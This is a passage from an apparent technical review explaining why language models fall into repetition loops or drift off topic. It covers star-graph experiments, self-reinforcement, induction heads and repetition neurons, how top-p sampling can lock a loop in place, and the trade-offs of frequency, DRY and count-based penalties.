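Training lowers L, while the probabilities must still add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another can't lower the loss any further, so a small addition to any of the probabilities must reduce L at the same rate. That rate is p/q₀ for the easy step and (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) for each of the others. Setting them all equal to a constant μ gives q₀ = p/μ and qᵢ = (1 − p)/(nμ). These add up to 1/μ, so μ must be 1, and the solution is

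q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the correct step 70% of the time, so greedy decoding from the teacher's probabilities would always make progress. The student divides the 0.7 among five steps it can't distinguish, giving each 0.14. The easy step keeps its 0.3, so greedy decoding chooses it. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, greedy decoding chooses it again. At p = 0.3, three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause this, because each gets only 0.23.

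In ordinary text, a step is usually a phrase or sentence, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If five different correct steps all begin with "Therefore", their probabilities add up on that word, and greedy decoding might choose it over the easy step. So the result applies most directly when the alternatives begin with different tokens.

To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues used a puzzle in which each step is one token. Every training text lists the connections of a small star-shaped graph in random order, names a start and a goal, and then gives a walk between them. The start leads to a central node, or root. Five paths lead out from the root, and one of them reaches the goal. At every node the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the step from the root is difficult, because choosing the right path requires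 tracing it to its end.

They trained a Transformer with 85 million parameters on two million of these texts. Under greedy decoding it often went back and forth between the start and the root, as the proof predicts. It reached the goal in 5.5% of trials, while choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. (These figures come from a corrected version of the work, after a padding error in the original runs.)

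On a puzzle with shorter paths, the same 12-layer network learned to choose correctly and didn't loop. Smaller networks did loop. On average, a two-layer network went back from the root to the start 10 times per trial, and a one-layer network did so 53 times. This would explain why small reasoning models loop more than large ones with similar training.

Real models show signs of the same mechanism. In the letter-pairing problem on which OpenThinker3 1.5B looped, Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both student and teacher continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, as judge, found a key idea for solving the problem in 34 of the teacher's continuations and only one of the student's. Duan and colleagues found that loops of whole statements tend to begin when the model can't solve the problem but doesn't stop. Sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait" became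 unusually frequent, and the model restated the same ideas in new words before it repeated any wording. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* gives "Wait, let me reconsider…" as a typical span that loops repeat.

Some loops begin when the model isn't stuck. Duan and colleagues asked models to compute square roots and long divisions to hundreds of digits. Correct working can contain long runs of the same digits, and the models sometimes continued such a run indefinitely. Base models with no reasoning training did this about as often as many reasoning models, which suggests that repetition in a correct answer can be enough to start a loop.

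### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues changed the star puzzle so that the training walk chose one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end and, if it was wrong, returned to the start to choose again. The ideal probability of choosing each path from the start is 0.2, and the trained network came close, with errors of around 0.05.

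A path that was slightly too probable on one visit to the root was usually too probable on the next, and greedy decoding always chooses the most probable option, however small its advantage. The network visited its most frequent path almost 12 times per trial on average and reached the goal in only 44% of trials.

At least some of the persistence must come from the learned probabilities themselves, rather than from the network copying its previous choice. Its second-ranked path also stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never takes that path.

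OpenThinker3 1.5B similarly repeated an error on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The error implied that the last digit was 0, although the problem allowed only the digits 1 to 8. The model identified the contradiction, started again and made the same error, then repeated this cycle five more times. When each model continued from the first contradiction at temperature 0.7, the teacher corrected the mistake in all 50 continuations and the student in 19. Because the gap is so large, difficulty in learning the correct step probably also contributed to the repetition.

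In the puzzle, Pipis and colleagues solved the problem with a small change to the training text. Once a walk had included a path, they lowered that path's probability by 0.1 and divided the difference among the untried paths. A network trained on these walks never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

### Why a higher temperature is only a partial remedy

Loops become rarer as temperature rises, so most developers of reasoning models recommend a fairly high setting. The table in the worked example shows what temperature can and can't change. It starts from the student's probabilities, which are 0.30 for the easy step and 0.14 for each of the five others, only one of which is correct.

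| Temperature | Easy step | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Raising the temperature breaks the loop by making the easy step less likely, but it doesn't make the correct step more likely than the other four. At any temperature, the student takes the correct step at most one time in six, while the teacher takes it seven times in ten, so the student escapes the loop but then tries wrong paths.

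Responses were also longer than necessary in the experiments. At temperature 1, the network averaged 67 tokens per trial on a version of the hard puzzle whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. On the contest problems, OpenThinker3's student models also wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperature, even after most loops had disappeared. Temperature worked much better when the learning errors were small, as in the puzzle with randomly chosen paths. The network then reached the goal about 99% of the time, with responses as short as the ideal.

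Further training can change the probabilities themselves. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports how often a small reasoning model looped after each stage of its training. Imitating example answers barely helped, lowering the rate from 15.7% to 15.0%. Training on pairs of the model's own answers, with looping ones marked as worse, lowered it to 4.3%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated spans then lowered it to 0.4%. *Jais 3* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a training stage that teaches the model to prefer other tokens it already ranked as plausible over the first token of a loop. The Jais developers applied it to all six of their models, which range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters.

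### Data or network?

The explanations from data and from learning errors are compatible. Reasoning models train on text full of restating, checking and backtracking, so going back is always an available step. Pipis and colleagues suggest that this is one reason these models loop more than chat models. Learning errors can then make going back the most probable step, which greedy decoding always selects. In the worked example, a step that makes up 30% of the training text becomes 100% of the output. This amplification may also partly explain why GPT-2 produced thirteen times as much repetition as human text, although Li and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

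If the training text determined whether a model repeats itself, models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models. In the test, a program starts with two random tokens, finds the model's most probable next token, drops the older of the original two, and repeats the step with the remaining pair. Vera Zúñiga ran this from 96 starting pairs per model and counted how often the sequence ended in one token repeating forever.

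Several of the models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Among those with about 150 million parameters, the sequence settled on a single token from 43% of the starts in Pythia, 5% in GPT-Neo and none in RWKV or Mamba. RWKV and Mamba are not Transformers, but Pythia and GPT-Neo both are, so the type of design doesn't fully explain the difference. Size doesn't explain it either, since all four Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, often settled on one token, while all three GPT-Neo models, up to 2.7 billion, rarely did.

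In most of these Pythia and GPT-Neo models, the sequences reached the same token, the line break. The Pythia models then repeated it endlessly, while the larger GPT-Neo models reached it just as often but moved on to other tokens. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token the sequences reach, and that something in the network determines whether they keep repeating it. The cause within the network is still unknown because the model families also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and data order.

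A second comparison used two versions of Pythia, one trained on the Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. The results were almost identical, at 46% and 43%. This is only weak evidence against the data account, because the second model was trained for about one and a half passes over the smaller copy, and so was trained on much of its text twice.

The census is also evidence against inflow as a cause. The tokens where sequences ended had high inflow in 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, but common tokens generally do. When Vera Zúñiga compared each with 50 tokens of similar frequency, its inflow stood out in only one model. This agrees with Li and colleagues' merging experiment.

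The comparison shows that models of similar size trained on the same text can behave differently on this test, but the test is far from ordinary use because the model is given only two tokens at a time and no prompt. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) reports that with a window of 16 tokens, four of six models no longer settled on a single token from any start. Adding nine tokens of text in front could also move a model from one class of behaviour to another. Vera Zúñiga didn't measure repetition in generated text, so GPT-Neo may loop as often as Pythia when it continues a real passage.

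## Why a repetition does not end

Repetition becomes a serious fault when a sentence recurs until the output reaches its token limit. At every step the model gives some probability to tokens that would end the loop, but each copy of the sentence raises the probability of another, and many decoding rules then discard the alternatives.

### Self-reinforcement

Holtzman and colleagues described repetition in GPT-2 as a positive feedback loop but gave only examples. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect using 3,000 sentences. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, gave it each sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. With "I love oranges", for example, the test compares the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

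After a single earlier copy of a sentence, more than 90% of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. With further copies, the probabilities rose almost steadily until they levelled off. This self-reinforcement occurred even in strings of randomly chosen words, so it doesn't depend on the sentence making sense. It was stronger in sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces highly probable sentences, so its output is especially prone to looping.

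Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to copy earlier text as a shortcut for predicting recurring names and set phrases, and that it extends this copying to whole sentences. It can't have learned to repeat sentences from loops in its training text, where only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

Their remedy, called DITTO, trains the model on artificial loops. Each training example is a real sentence repeated until it fills the model's input. If a token had probability pₙ₋₁ in the previous copy and has pₙ in the current one, the loss is

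−log(1 − |pₙ − λpₙ₋₁|).

The loss is lowest when a token's probability in one copy, pₙ, equals λ times its probability in the previous copy, pₙ₋₁. With λ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. Half of the training used these repeated examples and half used ordinary text, so that the model would still reuse names and phrases.

After DITTO training, the probability of repeated text fell with each copy instead of rising. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences dropped from 14.5% to 2.9%, and perplexity on real text improved slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3. The share of duplicate four-word sequences fell proportionally less, from 44% to 22%, compared with 1.1% in human text.

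Self-reinforcement also occurs in newer models. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated English and Chinese sentences up to 200 times in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They report log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability to the probability of all other tokens combined. A probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, and the typical token in a repeated sentence was above that level after a single copy. After 200 copies, its log-odds ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B. Log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 0.9975, while log-odds of 18 leave all other tokens a combined probability of about 1.5 in 100 million.

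### What does the copying

Researchers usually attribute much of the copying to induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If the context contains "I love oranges" and now ends in "I love", the head attends to the earlier "oranges" and raises the probability that "oranges" comes next. Every further copy adds another place where "oranges" followed "love".

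The same heads help a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested whether they could remove repetition without removing this ability. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random sequences repeated four times and ranked its 1,024 attention heads by how strongly each attended to the matching place in earlier copies. Switching off the top 3% at the start of a loop sharply reduced repetition. But it also made the model much worse at learning from ten examples that strings such as XHXH belong in one class and strings such as ZEWF in another. The share of patterned strings it classified correctly fell by about 77 percentage points.

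Neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation after attention, also contribute. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before and after the repetition began. A small number of neurons became much more active, and the activity of the strongest ones kept rising as the loop went on. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a second group in the middle of the network.

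Artificially activating these neurons made models repeat themselves. In one text about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying from the context in general rather than promoting particular words. Switching them off stopped at most 35% of loops. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem and that the other 70% remains unexplained.

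Switching off repetition neurons can reduce repetition, but how much this harms the model's success with patterns depends on which layers the neurons are in. When Doan and colleagues switched off 250 of them in the last fifth of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, repetition fell by up to 40%, but success with patterns also fell, by 38 to 68 points depending on the task. Switching off 250 in the middle layers also reduced repetition, and success with patterns fell by at most 7 points. They propose that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate neurons that reproduce it. The evidence for that order is indirect, since it comes from removing the heads and neurons separately and together.

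Induction heads also connect the two explanations of how repetition begins. Vera Zúñiga cites two experiments. In one, repeated training data damaged these heads more than other parts of the network. In the other, the frequency of repeated word pairs in the data determined whether the heads formed. The training text therefore helps form the heads that later sustain a loop.

### More than one way to sustain a loop

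Copying by induction heads doesn't explain every loop. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) had a model produce the same loop in two settings. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences, and under greedy decoding 82% of the continuations became repetitive. In the natural setting, the prompt was the original text leading up to the loop. In the copying setting, it was only the looping span, written out twice.

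The network behaved differently in the two settings, although the output was identical. In the natural setting, the model gave the loop's tokens high probabilities from the first cycle, and many attention heads each contributed a little. In the copying setting, the probabilities started much lower and rose steeply after the second cycle. A few heads strongly favoured the loop, while others increasingly favoured tokens that would end it.

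Two heads were active in both settings, but in the natural setting they reached full strength only after two cycles. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop begins through some broader process and that its first copies then activate the copying mechanism. This fits the unexplained 70% in the neuron experiment. But the difference was much smaller in a 70-million-parameter model, and the measurements on a 6.9-billion-parameter model were less reliable because the researchers had reduced its numerical precision.

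Top-p sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. With the copying prompt, the model usually returned to the same loop after several cycles, even at high values of p. With natural prompts it often entered a different loop, so sampling changed which words were repeated more than it reduced repetition.

As a loop grows, it also fills the part of the context that the model attends to most. Duan and colleagues found that attention in looping reasoning models concentrated on recent tokens, which by then all came from the previous cycle. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this state can be stable. In many models, attention depends on the content of tokens and the distance between them, not on their absolute position. Once the text repeats at regular intervals, both are nearly the same in every cycle, so the network repeats nearly the same computation.

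LoopGuard is a tool that detects a loop while the model is writing and deletes the repeated passage from the key-value cache, which stores earlier attention calculations. On a benchmark its developers designed to provoke loops, it lowered the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points. Deleting the passage can break the feedback because attention can no longer use the repeated text, but the network remains just as prone to loop again.

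### Editing single neurons

A permanent edit to the network would make it unnecessary to monitor every output. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tests such an edit on Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when asked for long factual lists. One answer named most of the first 47 constellations correctly and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41.

In the smallest model, E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 trials that the researchers had used to choose that neuron. The edit worked less well in 96 new trials, where it removed five of six loops but introduced three others, and the number of answers that ended normally fell from 90 to 81. Setting the three most influential neurons in the same layer to zero had also left some loops, evidently because other neurons could sustain them.

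Somewhat larger edits worked better. Across four Gemma models, the selected edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new trials. But in the two largest models, longer outputs often contained endless self-correction instead of verbatim loops, over a fact the model still couldn't recall, such as the title of a television episode.

In a test on another model, Qwen3.5-4B, many outputs no longer looped but still ran to the token limit, which a count of loops alone would miss. An edit to 100 neurons removed the repetition from 111 of 181 looping outputs, but 54 of those 111 still ran to the limit. Preference training with Liquid AI's method removed the repetition from all 181, but 113 still ran to the limit.

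### How long a loop lasts

A small change at the start of a loop is often enough to stop it. *FOCUS & RePAIR* replaced only the first two tokens of each loop with alternatives from the model's top two candidates and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling. Once the text has repeated many times, whether the loop ends depends on how much probability the decoding rule still gives to tokens that would break it.

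Chen and Wang derived an exact formula for this. Suppose that the repeated span has L tokens and that the context already contains n copies. Let qₙ,ₗ be the probability that the decoding rule chooses the l-th token of the next copy, given that it has chosen all the earlier ones. The loop completes another copy only if this happens at every position, so by the chain rule the probability of another copy is

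Qₙ = qₙ,₁ × qₙ,₂ × … × qₙ,L.

Starting from k copies, the probability of at least m more is then

Qₖ × Qₖ₊₁ × … × Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁.

The formula is easy to apply because the context is known in advance as long as the loop continues. Researchers can write out the repeated text, run the model over it once and read off the probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce a loop.

If every copy has the same probability Q, the probability of at least m more copies is Qᵐ. The expected number of further copies is the sum of these probabilities, Q + Q² + Q³ + …, which equals Q / (1 − Q). For example, if a span has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability of another copy is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Under pure sampling, the expected number of further copies is then about 9.5, and the probability of at least 50 more is about 0.7%.

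Self-reinforcement makes real loops last longer, because Q rises with each copy. Under pure sampling, a loop can continue forever only if the chance of leaving after each copy, 1 − Q, shrinks fast enough that the sum of these chances is finite. A chance of 1/n after n copies would guarantee an eventual exit, but a chance of 1/n² would not. In Chen and Wang's measurements, the typical chance of leaving after 200 copies ranged from about one in ten per copy in Llama-3.2-3B to one in 6,300 in Qwen3-8B.

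### How top-p sampling removes the exit

Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.99 is the only candidate. All other tokens are discarded, and its probability is rescaled to 1. Chen and Wang call this a lock. For p above 0.5, it occurs whenever the loop's next token has a probability of at least p.

In the ten-token example, top-p keeps only the loop's token at all ten positions, so the loop never ends. If even one position is weaker, the loop can end. Suppose one of the ten tokens has a probability of 0.85 and the runner-up has 0.06. Top-p keeps both, and the probability of the loop's token becomes 0.85/0.91, or 0.934.

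| Ten-token span | Decoding rule | Probability of another copy | Expected further copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens at 0.99 | Pure sampling | 0.904 | 9.5 |
| All tokens at 0.99 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | 1 | No end |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.85 | Pure sampling | 0.776 | 3.5 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.85 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.934 | 14.2 |

Even when top-p does not completely lock the model into this loop, it makes the loop last about four times as long. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p to prevent degenerate text, but it can prolong a loop once one has started.

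Temperature can make locks more likely. If the program applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, a probability of 0.823, instead of 0.9, is enough to lock a position. If it applies top-p first, temperature has no effect on locks, because a single remaining candidate gets a probability of 1 at any temperature. Greedy decoding locks most easily, since the loop's token only has to be the most probable one.

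Chen and Wang tested 150 repeated spans on each of the eleven models. Under top-p 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the spans, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten copies measured, while none were under pure sampling. But these figures come from loops that the researchers wrote out themselves, and a model might escape before a lock forms. In a distilled Qwen model, 88% of spans ended up locked, yet with only three copies in the context, the average chance of following the loop to the end of the test was under 0.1%, compared with 70% in Qwen3-8B.

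Chen and Wang also let models write freely, with the settings the models' developers recommend or similar ones. With prose prompts, none of Qwen3-4B's outputs looped, and 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's did. With prompts for structured output, such as JSON, tables and logs, the rates were 21% and 16%. In three other models, the rate for structured prompts ranged from 1% to 34%.

A loop can also use up the whole token budget without a lock. At temperature 0.6 with no truncation, where no position can lock, 53 of Qwen3-4B's 360 structured outputs looped until the limit of 3,000 tokens, compared with 59 under the recommended settings. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 40 and 54. When the chance of leaving a loop is one in thousands per copy, the output will usually reach the limit before the loop ends. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the counts to 24 for Qwen3-4B and 0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

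### Fixed and growing penalties

Suppose a repetition penalty subtracts d from the score of the loop's next token and leaves the other scores unchanged. The token's log-odds then fall by d. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 can choose only this token when its log-odds are at least 2.2, so with the penalty, its log-odds before the subtraction must be at least 2.2 + d.

A fixed penalty therefore only raises the threshold at which a loop locks. Penalties of 1, 2 and 3 raise it from a probability of 0.9 to 0.961, 0.985 and 0.9945. Since self-reinforcement can push log-odds to between 6 and 18, many loops eventually pass even these thresholds. In practice the penalty often lowers the scores of competing tokens too, which weakens its effect further.

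A penalty that keeps growing will eventually exceed any fixed log-odds and let the model leave the repetition, provided that tokens not yet in the text retain some probability. Chen and Wang compared growing penalties with fixed or capped ones, applying top-p 0.9 after each. The ranges exclude Gemma-2-2B, in which even the fixed and capped penalties unlocked most spans.

| Penalty | Strength as the loop continues | Spans still locked |
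|---|---|---|
| Presence penalty: the same deduction for any token already used | Fixed | 77–100% |
| Frequency penalty, counting uses in the last 64 tokens | Capped | 56–99% |
| Frequency penalty, counting uses in the whole text | Grows with every copy | 0% |

The two frequency penalties differ only in how far back they count. By default, llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, counts only the last 64 tokens. A token can appear at most 64 times in that window, and usually appears far fewer, so the deduction soon stops growing.

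Counting repeats over the whole text also penalizes ordinary words, which recur in normal writing. With a frequency penalty over the entire output, Llama-3.1-8B produced only 43% of the list items that prompts asked for, down from 66%. Other general penalties cause similar damage. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a strong penalty on a Gemma model turned a standard command in the Rust programming language into one that doesn't exist, and "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

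### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", targets sequences instead of single tokens. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe how it works. At each step, the program looks for the longest passage at the end of the text that also occurs earlier. It then penalises only the token that would continue the match. With the default settings, a match of n tokens leads to a deduction of

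0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻² for n ≥ 2.

DRY penalises a two-token match by 0.8 and a ten-token match by about 70, enough to break any loop that Chen and Wang measured. To protect formatting, it doesn't let matches extend across newlines, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, known as sequence breakers, and it never penalises the breakers themselves.

Weidmann and colleagues tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The share of steps at which a model extended a match of four or more tokens fell by 47%. Random changes to the scores at the same rate had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the matching causes the reduction.

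The sequence breakers also limit the penalty. If the longest stretch between two breakers in a loop is six tokens, the match is at most five tokens long when the sixth is sampled. The deduction then never exceeds 4.3, so top-p 0.9 still leaves the repeated token as the only option wherever its log-odds were 6.5 or more before the deduction. DRY is weakest in structured output, where loops are most common, because such text is full of colons, quotation marks and line breaks.

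Chen and Wang tested this by inserting colons into repeated sentences at regular intervals. With six tokens between colons, 61% of the spans that had locked under top-p alone stayed locked under DRY. With eight, only 0.2% did. When they inserted semicolons instead, which aren't breakers, DRY unlocked every span. When six models wrote freely, 199 loops occurred despite DRY, and none had a stretch of more than seven tokens between breakers.

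Their solution is to count copies as well as measure the length of the match. The count-based penalty counts the earlier places where the same 24 tokens led to the same next token, ignoring breakers. The deduction is 0.8 at the second such place and triples at each one after that, reaching 21.6 at the fifth. The most strongly preferred loop token in their measurements would have required a deduction of 37.6, which the penalty exceeds at the sixth place. They tested it with DRY's length-based penalty, a combination they call DRY-C, and in place of it. The table gives totals for 1,800 structured outputs from five models.

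| Penalty | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY-C | 34 | 0 |
| Count-based penalty only | 92 | 1 |

With DRY-C instead of DRY, near-repetition replaced some verbatim loops. In Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs with no loop but mostly near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%, but the share with either problem fell from 21.1% to 14.4%.

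### What penalties cost

Correct text often has to repeat itself, and DRY penalises that repetition too. In Chen and Wang's tests on two sets of mathematics problems, the school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, DRY lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. The largest drop was Qwen3-4B's on MATH-500, from 83.0% to 68.8%. A derivation has to restate the same expressions, and DRY starts to penalise them after two matching tokens. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer.

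Weidmann and colleagues had found no such drop on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 92.1% without DRY and 92.0% with it. They searched only the last 1,024 tokens for matches, while Chen and Wang searched 4,096. Shortening the range to 1,024 recovered only 5 points of Qwen3-4B's loss on MATH-500 and made almost no difference for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model or the easier problems may explain the rest of the difference, but neither group tested them separately.

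The count-based penalty on its own kept accuracy within about one point of the original on both sets. It applies only when a 24-token match has already recurred, and few derivations contain one. The length-based penalty works better for lists, though, because it pushes models towards new items. In four of the five models, outputs under DRY contained 4 to 7 percentage points more of the requested items than outputs under the count-based penalty alone.

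Both penalties apply even to repetition that a user has asked for. When prompts required exact copies of a sentence, paragraph or chorus, DRY reduced the success rate from over 90% to about 10%. On a stricter version of the test, Qwen3-4B succeeded 126 times out of 160 with no penalty, 29 times with DRY and 76 times with the count-based penalty alone. In tasks that required a fixed note in every record of a table or file, the models under DRY inserted extra spaces into later copies. The spaces broke the match and avoided the penalty, but made those copies wrong.

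## How a continuation drifts off topic or stops saying anything

Pure sampling, which draws each token from the model's unchanged probabilities, almost never leads to loops. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues, 0.22% of GPT-2 Large's texts ended in a loop under pure sampling, compared with 73.66% under greedy decoding. The rate for human texts was 0.28%. But pure sampling also produced the "Bolivian Cavalleros", because a method that can pick any token will sometimes pick one that doesn't fit.

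### The unreliable tail

At most positions in a text, most of the vocabulary is unsuitable. The model gives each unsuitable token a tiny probability, but there are tens of thousands of them, so their combined probability is higher than it should be. Holtzman and colleagues call these tokens the unreliable tail.

Suppose 40,000 of a vocabulary's 50,000 tokens would be bad choices at every position, and the model gives each of them a probability of one in two million, for a total of 2%. The probability that a 200-token text avoids them all is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%, so about 98% of such texts contain at least one bad token, and the average text contains four. A better model might give the bad tokens a total probability of only 0.1%. Then 18% of 200-token texts would contain at least one, as would 86% of 2,000-token texts.

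Even four odd words in 200 can affect the rest of a text, because they become part of the context for everything that follows. GPT-2 Large gave its own samples a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 12.4 for human text. Holtzman and colleagues take this as a sign that unlikely tokens make it hard for the model to return to normal text. Under pure sampling, its continuation of the news item about stranded whales moved on to seabirds and seals, then to something called the "Holden CS118", and then to the migration of the "umidauda", an animal that doesn't exist.

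### From one bad token to the next

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, show an extreme case with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in its training text. They mixed in a small, equal probability for every word in the vocabulary. One sample began as a medical description and then broke down into unrelated words, including "uncle", "Volvo" and "prostate". Once the program draws a word that never followed the previous four, the next context doesn't appear in the training text either. It has no counts, so only the equal probabilities remain and the next word is random too.

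Without the added probability, the 5-gram model's text stayed coherent over short stretches but could still drift off topic. A passage about a flight controller for drones ended with "everyone involved lived to sing another day". The model uses only four words of context, so it can change the subject even when each word fits the ones just before it.

Neural models handle new contexts better because they can use what they learned from similar ones. Researchers disagree about how much better, and their dispute is about exposure bias. This is the mismatch between training, in which the model predicts each token from human-written text, and generation, in which it predicts each token from its own earlier output. If that output differs from human writing, the model may make more mistakes, which make the context even less like human writing.

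*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) measures this with a method from imitation learning, where a self-driving car trained on human driving may slowly leave the road. Let ε be the model's average error per token when the preceding text is human-written, and T the length of the text. If mistakes don't affect later predictions, the total error is Tε. In the worst case, it grows to T²ε. Doubling the length doubles the error in the first case and quadruples it in the second.

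The smallest GPT-2 continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. Nobody knows the true probabilities of human writing, so a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia was used as a substitute. The total error grew almost quadratically with length. The table gives the excess over Tε and the repetition in the output.

| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
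|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 22% |
| Pure sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 17% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

The results are better evidence about repetition than about drift. Sampling at temperature 1.2 has the lowest excess error, although it gives the unreliable tail more probability, and top-p does worse than pure sampling. The accompanying quality measures cover only repetition and vocabulary, and random words would also score well on them. In an example about the blockade of Savannah in the American Civil War, sampling at temperature 1.2 produced a "Battle of Camp Amish" and placed Fort Laramie in Mississippi. The substitute for human writing is another weakness, because it was also trained on human text and is least reliable in strange contexts.

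*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested for exposure bias more directly. A Transformer trained on Wikipedia received a 20-token opening, followed by 20 to 60 tokens from either the real article or the model's own output, and then wrote the next 20 tokens. If exposure bias were serious, those 20 tokens would be much better after the real text, and the gap would widen as the prefix got longer. Crowdworkers rated the continuations of real text only about 1% higher for quality and about 3% higher for consistency with the context, and neither gap clearly widened.

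The model also recovered from damaged prefixes. Shuffling all the words in a prefix lowered an automatic quality score by 6% to 10%, but the effect faded as the model wrote more. After a shuffled passage about an air force officer named Headlam, it wrote a clear sentence about who replaced Headlam in October 1942.

But a text can recover its fluency without returning to its subject. When GPT-2 moved from whales to petrels, a good sentence about petrels would have scored well for quality, and perhaps for consistency with the lines just before it. A model that ignored its context entirely would pass the test used by He and colleagues, as they acknowledge.

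A rating experiment by Hewitt and colleagues comes closer to measuring drift. They showed people the first 35 tokens of a document and the last 70 tokens of two versions, one written by a human and one generated by GPT-2 Large with top-p sampling. Each version was at least 900 tokens long. Asked which ending was more likely to belong to the same document, people chose the human one in 56 of 100 comparisons and the model's in 43. The task is hard because human articles also change the subject, but if errors compounded without limit, the difference should have been much larger.

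*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains in theory when errors compound as texts get longer. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that the model and the true distribution assign to whole texts. If the model's design can represent the true distribution exactly, the error need not grow with length. Otherwise, likelihood training can produce a model whose error is larger than the lowest the design allows by a factor proportional to the length. For example, if the lowest possible error were 0.0001, the trained model could have an error of around 0.1 on 1,000-token texts, ignoring constants. Any loss that adds up separate terms for each token has this limitation, and the known method that avoids it entirely is computationally impractical.

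Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reply that this growth depends on how error is measured. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the human and model distributions of whole texts, which likelihood training minimises. By this measure, a trained model's error is at most the best model's error times a constant that does not depend on length, plus an error from limited data that grows with length. The divergence is the sum of per-token errors, so even the best model's total usually rises as texts get longer. Those errors are averaged over human-written contexts, so the divergence only indirectly measures error when the model continues its own text.

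These theorems show what can happen, and the experiments suggest that the effect is real but modest in ordinary sampling. But the experiments all used small models designed in 2019, and none followed a text for more than about a thousand tokens.

### Why truncation helps

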